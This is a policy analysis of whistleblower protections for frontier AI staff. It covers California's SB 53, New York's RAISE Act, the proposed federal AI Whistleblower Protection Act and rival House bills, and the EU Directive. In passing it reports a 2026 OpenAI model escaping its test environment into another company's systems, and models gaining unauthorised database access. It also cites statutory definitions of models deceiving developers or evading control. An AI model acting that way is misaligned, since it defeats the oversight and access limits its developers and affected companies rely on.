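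Newsom then asked experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, how the state should regulate frontier AI. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, calling their approach "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices, and the state would have ways to check them, including through insiders. According to San Francisco Public Press, the experts recommended protection for all employees, contractors and third parties. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* praised them for stressing how much whistleblowers matter, but found that the recommendations fell short of international best practice.

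Wiener said he based SB 53 on the experts' report. Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. He also asked several AI companies for suggestions and held talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents some of them. Anthropic gave "technical assistance" and later publicly supported the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi partly shared this concern and thought that protecting too many people would encourage unfair use of the protections.

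Between September 2 and 5, 2025, amendments replaced dozens of lines of SB 53. They limited the new protection to employees with safety duties, dropped outside audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and the legislature does not publish who requests amendments. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, had supported an early draft and regretted the result.

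Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. The advocacy group ARI quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough" in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

### Who is covered

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of its affiliates.

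Outsiders can't easily tell which companies meet the computing threshold, because the law doesn't require companies to publish how much computing power they used. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. These counts have probably grown since, because newer models tend to need more computing power and xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue counts toward xAI's size under the law.

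Within these companies, the new protection is for "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
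- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition could be read broadly to include everyone in information security, since they all help to prevent unauthorised access, or narrowly to include only the few safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks it probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, but expects that a court may have to decide. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 could bring the question to court.

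SB 53 excludes contractors on either reading, unless they can persuade a court that a long full-time engagement made them employees. Frontier developers often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models, so some of the first people to see a danger have no protection under the law. Outside firms that evaluate models aren't protected either.

### What they may report, and to whom

A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

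- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information already publicly available in much the same form. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

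The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. They may tell California's Attorney General, a "federal authority", a manager above them or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem, and they don't have to report to the company first. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may exclude members of Congress. The law does not cover disclosures to journalists, even when the danger is imminent.

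A less obvious omission from the law's protected recipients is the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports. An employee who directly warned that office about a danger that broke no law could lose protection, although the Attorney General may pass such warnings on to it.

### The internal channel and the remedies

Large developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except those accused in it. Under OpenAI's policy, by contrast, a safety concern goes to the board only if the Compliance team escalates it.

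The law does not specify who should run this channel, so a company could assign it to its own lawyers. It also does not explicitly forbid a company from working out who wrote an anonymous report. LawAI points out that identifying the author is easier when few people are allowed to use the channel.

An employee can also use the channel properly and still be unprotected from retaliation, because using the channel requires only good faith, while protection requires reasonable cause. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded worry, and is then identified and fired, could therefore have no claim under SB 53.

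An employee who suffers retaliation for a protected report can sue under the contributing-factor test and recover legal fees if they win. They can also ask for an early injunction. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and it must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal. SB 53 has no provision on whether a dismissed employee can recover lost equity, but an order that kept someone in their job might also let their shares keep vesting.

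The state's penalty for retaliation is small. A large developer could owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a required safety document, but at most $10,000 for firing the employee who reported the failure. The employee's lawsuit could cost the company far more, so the main deterrent depends on whether someone who has just lost their salary is willing to sue.

Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by giving each employee a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. This could help people like the insiders AIWI interviewed, many of whom did not understand their employers' reporting systems.

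### Safety promises that staff can report

SB 53's other provisions may protect more people than its whistleblower section does. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model. A developer must notify the Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although reasonable mistakes made in good faith are exempt.

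A company that fails any of these duties breaks state law, so section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any of its California employees who report the failure. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for employees who are not "covered". They may report a violation to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. LawAI considers this SB 53's major success.

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical employee who was fired from a company that had misrepresented its test results. If the company were a frontier developer in California, that employee would now have a good claim.

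But the company writes its own framework, so it decides how much to promise. It can later weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Employees cannot report a breach of a promise that the company never made or has already withdrawn, so a vague framework leaves them with less to report.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow, because most of the definition covers only incidents that have already harmed someone. A model that escapes its test environment and reaches another company's systems, as one at OpenAI did in 2026, would qualify only if it caused serious harm or deceived its developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. If an incident does not qualify, SB 53 does not require the company to report it, and an employee outside the safety team has no reporting violation to complain about.

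Only the Attorney General can sue for the $1 million penalties, and only large developers face them. ARI also objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. That is a serious weakness in the law, and it makes whistleblower tips more important.

### Two employees, one test result

San Francisco Public Press concluded that the law's wording gives "a misleading impression of broad whistleblower protections". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the outlet that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger was large enough to report. LawAI also worries that the high threshold will deter people from reporting, but it considers the protection for reporting dangers that don't involve breaking the law an important advance.

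Suppose two employees of a large AI developer in San Francisco read the same test results. One tests whether models can help make biological weapons, and the other is an engineer preparing the new model for launch. The results show that the model gives expert help with a pathogen that could kill thousands. The company has described the results honestly, and its framework allows the launch.

The tester is almost certainly a covered employee and can take the results to the Attorney General. She does not need to prove how many people would die, only that she had reasonable cause to believe the danger was that serious. Rosenberg's "crystal ball" therefore overstates the difficulty here. The engineer knows as much as she does but has no protection, because his job does not include managing the risk and the company has broken no law. His safest option may be to persuade her to report.

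If the company had lied about the results, or had skipped a safeguard that its framework required, both of them could report it.

If the tests instead show that the model would help criminals attack hospital computers, and staff expect that an attack could kill 30 people, the tester loses her special protection. The expected deaths are too few, and the law doesn't cover human-directed cyberattacks, however many people they might kill. Deaths spread over many separate incidents may not count either, even if hundreds of people would die in total.

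The critics are therefore right about contractors, about engineers who discover a danger that breaks no law, and about dangers that are grave but not catastrophic. They are wrong about timing, because a covered employee can report any danger that meets the catastrophic-risk standard before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report a violation. San Francisco Public Press describes employees as unprotected before harm occurs unless they predict a catastrophe, and its comparison with other laws omits even that exception. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines whose job qualifies and what the company must report, but it does not limit employees to reporting harm that has already happened.

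Employees of defence contractors, and employees in New York and Illinois, already had protection for reporting dangers that broke no law, so Wiener exaggerated when he called this protection "a very bold new step".

SB 53 could protect the tester's job, but the tester's report might not stop the launch of the dangerous model. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if the company has not broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its plans. According to LawAI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks either.

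### The first year

The most detailed study of how California is carrying out SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026 and calls the law "a critical first step". It comes from the Carnegie Endowment, whose experts also helped write the report behind the law, so its favourable view of the basic approach is unsurprising.

The study finds that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The study recommends that the state improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats some basic choices as open, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

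California has not yet had to publish any figures on whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must issue an annual report with anonymised totals of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which helps protect the people who made them but prevents outsiders from checking how the state responded.

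The first totals will be hard to interpret. They will leave out reports that employees made only to their company or to a federal authority. A low number could mean that there were few dangers, or that few employees knew about the law or trusted it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's counts have the same problem, but it can send inspectors to interview staff, while SB 53 gives no agency that job.

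LawAI urged both state offices to acquire enough technical expertise to judge what they receive. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

### The engineer who sued xAI

On June 9, 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in California state court. Kim joined in 2024 and later led work on research tools for the Grok chatbot. He says he repeatedly warned managers that Grok lacked safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. According to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, he alleges that co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected the safety measures he proposed, although Musk expected proper testing. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to company leaders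 on AI safety.

Kim cannot rely on SB 53 because it took effect more than three months after his dismissal. He accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge under older California law. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by an employment law firm, he says he lost equity and is seeking punitive damages as well as compensation.

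Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, so Kim may need to show more than that Grok was dangerous. He therefore argues in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". xAI could reply that he was predicting violations rather than reporting one. If the court accepts that his warnings were protected, the timing of his dismissal should help him under California's 90-day presumption.

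SB 53 might not have solved Kim's problem even if it had been in force. Help with weapons of mass destruction could meet the catastrophic-risk standard, but discrimination and misinformation would not. He would also have had to show that he was responsible for managing such risks, and building research tools may not qualify. A definition based on job duties can exclude an employee who takes on safety work because nobody else will.

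Neither company had responded to the allegations when Reuters reported the suit. By early December 2026, neither had responded publicly and no ruling had been reported.

### New York asks for reports

On September 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James invited people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure whistleblower portal on her office's website, where they can remain anonymous. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, says the invitation is open to any worker with relevant inside knowledge and does not name a company or an investigation. In California, SB 53 lets covered employees use the state's whistleblower hotline, but LawAI found no legal requirement that the hotline keep callers anonymous or their reports confidential.

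The portal makes reporting easier but doesn't legally protect employees from being fired for it, so New York employees depend on other laws for that protection. An early version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included protections for whistleblowers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53. She proposed replacing the whole text with wording taken largely from SB 53, but the bill's sponsors kept some stronger provisions on accountability and liability. She signed the bill in December 2025.

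Under the final act, whistleblowers must rely on New York's general law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to San Francisco Public Press. This law is better than SB 53 for many AI workers because it covers contractors, does not depend on a person's duties and can apply to a serious danger to a single person. If the two employees who read the pathogen results and a contractor who had run the tests worked in New York, all three could report the results. The expected 30 deaths in the hospital case would also be more than enough to qualify. Lawyers in Bloomberg Government were therefore too generous in calling California's law the "high-water mark" among the states, at least on these points. California does require an anonymous internal channel with regular reports to directors, which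 New York's general law does not.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give staff more violations to report. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds as California's, but developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Those reports will be exempt from New York's public records law. Attorney General Letitia James will be able to sue companies that do not comply. Until the act takes effect, she can use laws on data security, hacking, privacy and fraud.

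All these powers apply only when someone has broken the law, although James also asked for reports of "unsafe" practices. A New York employee who reveals a danger that breaks no law may therefore keep their job, but the Attorney General may be unable to act on the report.

On November 17 James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The unit will also handle digital scams and threats to privacy and, from June 2027, enforce new rules on children's use of chatbots (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026)). Reports about frontier models may have to compete for the unit's attention with far more numerous consumer complaints.

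A separate state office within the Department of Financial Services registers large developers and will receive their incident reports. It opened its own website, the RAISE Portal, in November. An employee who wants to report their company should use the Attorney General's portal instead.

Many frontier AI staff work in California, and they should be careful about using New York's portal. SB 53 protects reports to "the Attorney General", which in a California statute presumably means California's. A tester in San Francisco who used the portal to report a danger that broke no law might find that New York's law did not cover her job and that SB 53 did not protect a report made to New York. Anonymity would then be her only protection, and she could be identified if only a few colleagues had seen the same results.

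## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and rival federal proposals in the United States

California and New York differ in which AI workers they protect and which dangers those protections cover, and most other states protect only workers who report lawbreaking. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, would give AI staff in every state the same federal rights. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with five other senators in May 2025. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460, and neither chamber has passed its version.

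Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons argued in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government.

### What staff could report

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or otherwise. Emerging technology is anything that matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time. An engineer could therefore report that too many people can copy a new model's weights, even if nobody has stolen them and the company hasn't broken any rules. A model that breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did in 2026, might not count, because no person has acquired it.

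An AI violation can be either of two things:

- a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed during it;
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The second of these makes the bill unusual because it covers dangers even when no law is broken. Unlike SB 53, it also sets no minimum number of deaths.

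Read literally, however, the bill might not protect the first warning about a danger, which is usually the most useful one. If a tester finds a danger and tells her manager the same day, the company has not yet failed to respond to it.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. It applies to almost any employer, including a hospital that uses AI to read scans, and excludes only common products with AI built in, such as word processors. At a frontier developer, it would cover the engineer preparing a dangerous model for launch and the contractor who tested it. SB 53's protection for reporting dangers generally covers neither.

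Staff may report to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. They may also report directly to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. The list does not include journalists. It may also exclude a government body that tests models but has no regulatory role, even though that body might understand the report best.

The whistleblower must reasonably believe that the reported conduct is a vulnerability or a violation. This standard is somewhat stricter than the "good faith" that Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes.

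The bill also protects only a "lawful act", and it does not widen the federal immunity from trade-secret claims, which covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. An employer could argue that an engineer who gave a regulator confidential results about a lawful but dangerous model had acted unlawfully and so had no protection. A court might well reject that argument, since accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could rule it out by adding one sentence to the bill.

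### From a complaint to federal court

An employee who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill borrows the procedure from AIR21, the aviation statute, including its contributing-factor test. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

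Under the bill, an employee must complain to the department before suing, and AIR21 allows only 90 days for that complaint. The employee can then sue up to six years after the retaliation or three years after learning the relevant facts, but never after ten years. Unless Congress adds a longer deadline for the complaint, someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer may lose the claim.

An employee who wins gets reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

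No contract, policy or condition of employment can waive these rights, and an employer can't force the employee into arbitration first. Any waiver of these rights in OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements would have been void. The company could still have asked people to sign one, and some would have believed it was binding.

The bill only prohibits retaliation. It offers no reward and, unlike SB 53, doesn't require companies to run an anonymous channel or tell staff about their rights. It also wouldn't require any agency to investigate the reported danger.

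### Support without a vote

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he cannot schedule a vote on it himself. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page *S. 1792* listed only one co-sponsor among the labor committee's 23 members and no action since the referral.

The bill has support from both parties and outside groups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the labour committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill.

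In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment has no effect unless both chambers accept it, and in early December Congress was still debating what the defence bill should contain. S. 1792 will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

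### What AIWI would change

In July 2026 AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, published a detailed critique of the bill. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill and say it already meets most of the standards for a strong whistleblower law, but they propose five groups of amendments.

**Subject matter.** They would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. This somewhat overstates the burden, since the employee needs only a reasonable belief on both points. But the deletion would also protect the tester who warns her manager before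 the company has had time to respond.

Gitau and colleagues would also extend the bill to violations of state AI law and name state regulators and attorneys general as permitted recipients of reports. The bill protects someone who reports a breach of federal law, but Congress has passed few rules for frontier AI, and states are moving faster. An employee who reported that a developer had ignored the safety framework required by California's SB 53 would have no federal claim. California's general whistleblower law already protects that report if the employee works in California, so covering state violations would matter most to remote staff and employees in other states' offices.

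Another amendment would protect people who help a colleague make a report or who refuse an order they reasonably believe would require them to break the law. Federal employees already have both protections.

AI developers often let independent evaluators test a model before release. An evaluator might notice that the developer had published only its favourable results or designed a test to understate what the model could do. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, but evaluators' own organisations usually pay them, and some evaluators test models under unpaid partnerships.

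Under the bill, an evaluator could bring a claim against her own organisation if it fired her for reporting the developer to a regulator. But she would have no claim against the developer if it cut off her access or pressed her employer to take her off the work. A warning to the developer's safety team might not count as a protected report, because the bill covers internal reports only when they go to people who work for the whistleblower's employer.

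Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the person's work under a contract. Evaluators could go directly to court where the Labor Department's procedure does not suit them.

They have a good precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In 2010 Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the act's whistleblower section, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that section. Many of the employees had lost because they worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries.

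Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a company that retaliates must compensate the employee but pays no fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fines for each violation of up to $10,000 for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe up to $50 million per violation, compared with a maximum of $10,000 for retaliation under SB 53.

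They also want prison terms for individuals who knowingly and wilfully retaliate, because a manager may care little about a fine that the company pays. The maximum would be one year, or five years if the manager used force or threats or if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. The five-year term is hard to justify, because a manager could face it for demoting someone who had reported such a danger, even without force or threats. It might also make managers afraid to discipline anyone who had raised a safety concern, even for serious misconduct. The fine seems more likely to change a company's behaviour, with fewer drawbacks.

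**Remedies.** The longest group of proposals deals with the ways in which AI staff are unusually easy to pressure:

- Back pay would expressly include equity. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested shares as thin and contested, and one recent decision, *Shah v. Skillz*, held that stock options are not wages.
- Courts would apply a 90-day presumption of retaliation, as in California.
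- Withdrawing a visa petition would count as retaliation. A foreign employee with a credible case could stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.
- Companies could not use contracts or threats to discourage reports, a ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.
- A court could protect the employee's job while the case continued.

The last of these may be partly redundant, because the AIR21 procedure that the bill adopts already allows early reinstatement. The visa proposal is probably the most valuable, because double back pay two years later does little to help someone who has had to leave the country.

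The bill never protects disclosures to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, the danger was serious and imminent, or the employee reasonably believed that an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Public disclosures of classified information would remain unprotected.

Companies would find this the hardest amendment to accept, because an employee who distrusted both managers and regulators could treat almost any official report as futile. Ganz and Koch, two of the same authors, advised against such protection in their guide for legislators. The protection would be easier to defend if it covered public disclosure only when danger was imminent or an official report had gone unanswered.

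### Section 113 of the House draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combined safety duties for frontier developers with many other measures, including school courses and research funding. Section 113 copied much of the Senate whistleblower bill but changed what staff could report.

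| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Section 113 of the House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lawbreaking | Breaches of federal law related to AI, or committed while developing, deploying or using it | Breaches of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI |
| Danger without lawbreaking | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Only through a reference to the law for federal employees |
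| Weak security | Lapses that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI | Not listed |
| Everyday products with AI built in | Mostly excluded | No exclusion |
| Who may report | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The same |
| To whom | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress | The same |
| Procedure | Labor Department, then federal court after 180 days | The same |
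| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs | The same |
| Contracts | Cannot waive these rights or require arbitration first | The same |

The draft is hard to interpret because it refers to the law for federal employees. Section 113 protects reporting AI violations and also "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of that law, one of which contains the "substantial and specific danger" standard.

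If a court decided that private employees could rely on these paragraphs, section 113 would be stronger than the Senate bill in several ways. Staff could report a danger without showing that the company had failed to respond. They could also report breaches of any law, including state law, and would be protected for refusing an unlawful order. But the paragraphs were written for government employees, so a court could equally decide that an engineer at a private company cannot make a disclosure "under" them. The engineer would then have no protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. Employees need to know whether they are protected before they risk their careers, and Congress could make this clear by adding the words about danger to the definition of an AI violation.

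Even on the narrow reading, staff would have had more to report than they do now, because the draft would have created new federal duties. A developer would have had to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one was hurt. The escape at OpenAI could have qualified, although it probably falls outside SB 53's definition. An employee who saw the company hide such an incident could have reported a breach of federal law.

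Those duties would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, while section 113 had no expiry date. Without renewal, staff might have kept their right to report violations, but with far fewer rules in force.

### Bills that leave whistleblowers out

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is narrower than the earlier draft. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as drawn from that draft. The bill has no whistleblower section, and none of the nine sections listed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) deals with retaliation. One possible reason is that employment law normally belongs to a different House committee from the two that received the bill.

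The omission is striking because whistleblowers now have no official with clear power to stop a launch, and the bill would create one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary found that the risk remained. Ignoring an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

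The largest developers would have to hire independent evaluators, who would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The June draft gave evaluators access to a developer's personnel as well as its records, but Trahan's summary of the July bill mentions only materials, records and assessments. If evaluators can't insist on speaking to staff, they may miss a danger that nobody has written down. An employee could still call the Commerce Department directly, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them.

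The FRONTIER Act would therefore work well with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, because it would give an official the power to act on warnings from the people whom the whistleblower bill would protect.

Anthropic has circulated its own proposal, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. None of those provisions would protect an employee who reported a danger. Anthropic said its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the new wording overrode SB 53, Anthropic's safety testers in California could lose protections they have now.

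Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day that a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such lawsuits would often depend on evidence from insiders. But the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects testimony only in proceedings brought by the government and in congressional investigations, so an employee who testified for an injured customer might have no claim under it.

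### The price of a federal law

Both House proposals would stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, a step known as federal preemption. AI companies have wanted this for years. The June draft combined three years of preemption with protection for staff in section 113. The FRONTIER Act kept preemption but dropped the staff protection.

The June override would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would not have affected general laws, judge-made remedies, or rules on how companies deploy AI, so California's section 1102.5 and New York's general whistleblower law would have survived. SB 53's protection for safety staff was more vulnerable. A company could have argued that it regulates AI development because it applies only to frontier developers, while an employee could have replied that it regulates employment.

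The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as its targets. The override doesn't cover retaliation, so SB 53's ban on it would have a good chance of surviving. SB 53's internal reporting channel is less likely to survive, because the FRONTIER Act defines transparency to include disclosures to any "other person" about how a developer manages catastrophic risks. A company could argue that this includes the monthly updates SB 53 requires for employees who report a danger.

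If federal duties replaced SB 53's, California's section 1102.5 would still protect employees there who reported that a company had broken the federal ones. Employees in states without a similar law might have no protection for reporting the same violations.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws argue that developers need a single set of rules. The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group was still arguing for national rules in late November.

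Staff could also benefit from uniform rules. A good federal law would give testers in San Francisco and New York the same protection and cover colleagues in states that offer almost none.

Opponents reply that Congress may remove more protection than it adds. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. States have also passed laws while Congress has not. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. If a federal law proved weak, Congress might take years to fix it, and states could not fill the gap in the meantime.

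The case for one rulebook is reasonable for audits and incident reports, where a developer would otherwise have to meet different states' forms and deadlines. It is much weaker for whistleblower protection, because a company that does not retaliate complies with every state's ban at once. Federal law already leaves room for stronger state protections in other industries, and companies can comply with both section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress could pass a national safety law with a sentence preserving state whistleblower laws, and companies would still get most of the uniformity they want.

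## The European Union: the Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office's reporting tool

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, covers many industries, whereas American law mostly protects whistleblowers one industry at a time. The Directive sets minimum standards that member states had to write into national law by December 2021. Employees therefore rely on their own country's law, which may give them more protection than the Directive requires.

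The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, financial services, nuclear safety, consumer protection and data protection. Following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose can count as a breach. Whistleblowers may report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely. They need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and that the Directive covered it.

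### Who can report, and to whom

The Directive can protect anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members, unpaid trainees, former staff, and job applicants who learn of one during recruitment. It also forbids retaliation against the whistleblower's helpers, colleagues and relatives, and against any company the whistleblower owns or works for.

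The Directive is broad enough to protect independent evaluators of AI models from retaliation by developers, which the US Senate bill would not do. An evaluator can report a breach at any organisation she deals with through her job, and cancelling her employer's contract because of the report counts as retaliation.

Private companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, but they may hire an outside firm to run it. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and assign an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the person who made the report what it has done or plans to do, and why. OpenAI's policy, by contrast, sets no deadline for reviewing an AI safety concern.

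National authorities must run external channels with the same deadlines, except that they can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. Whistleblowers can go to either the company or the authority first. Governments must encourage them to start with the company if it can deal with the breach effectively and they don't fear retaliation.

Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A whistleblower who reports anonymously keeps the Directive's protection if the employer later works out who they are.

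### Going public

Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill protects someone who takes a concern to the public. The Directive does, if the whistleblower meets one of these conditions:

- They reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
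- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or achieve little, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

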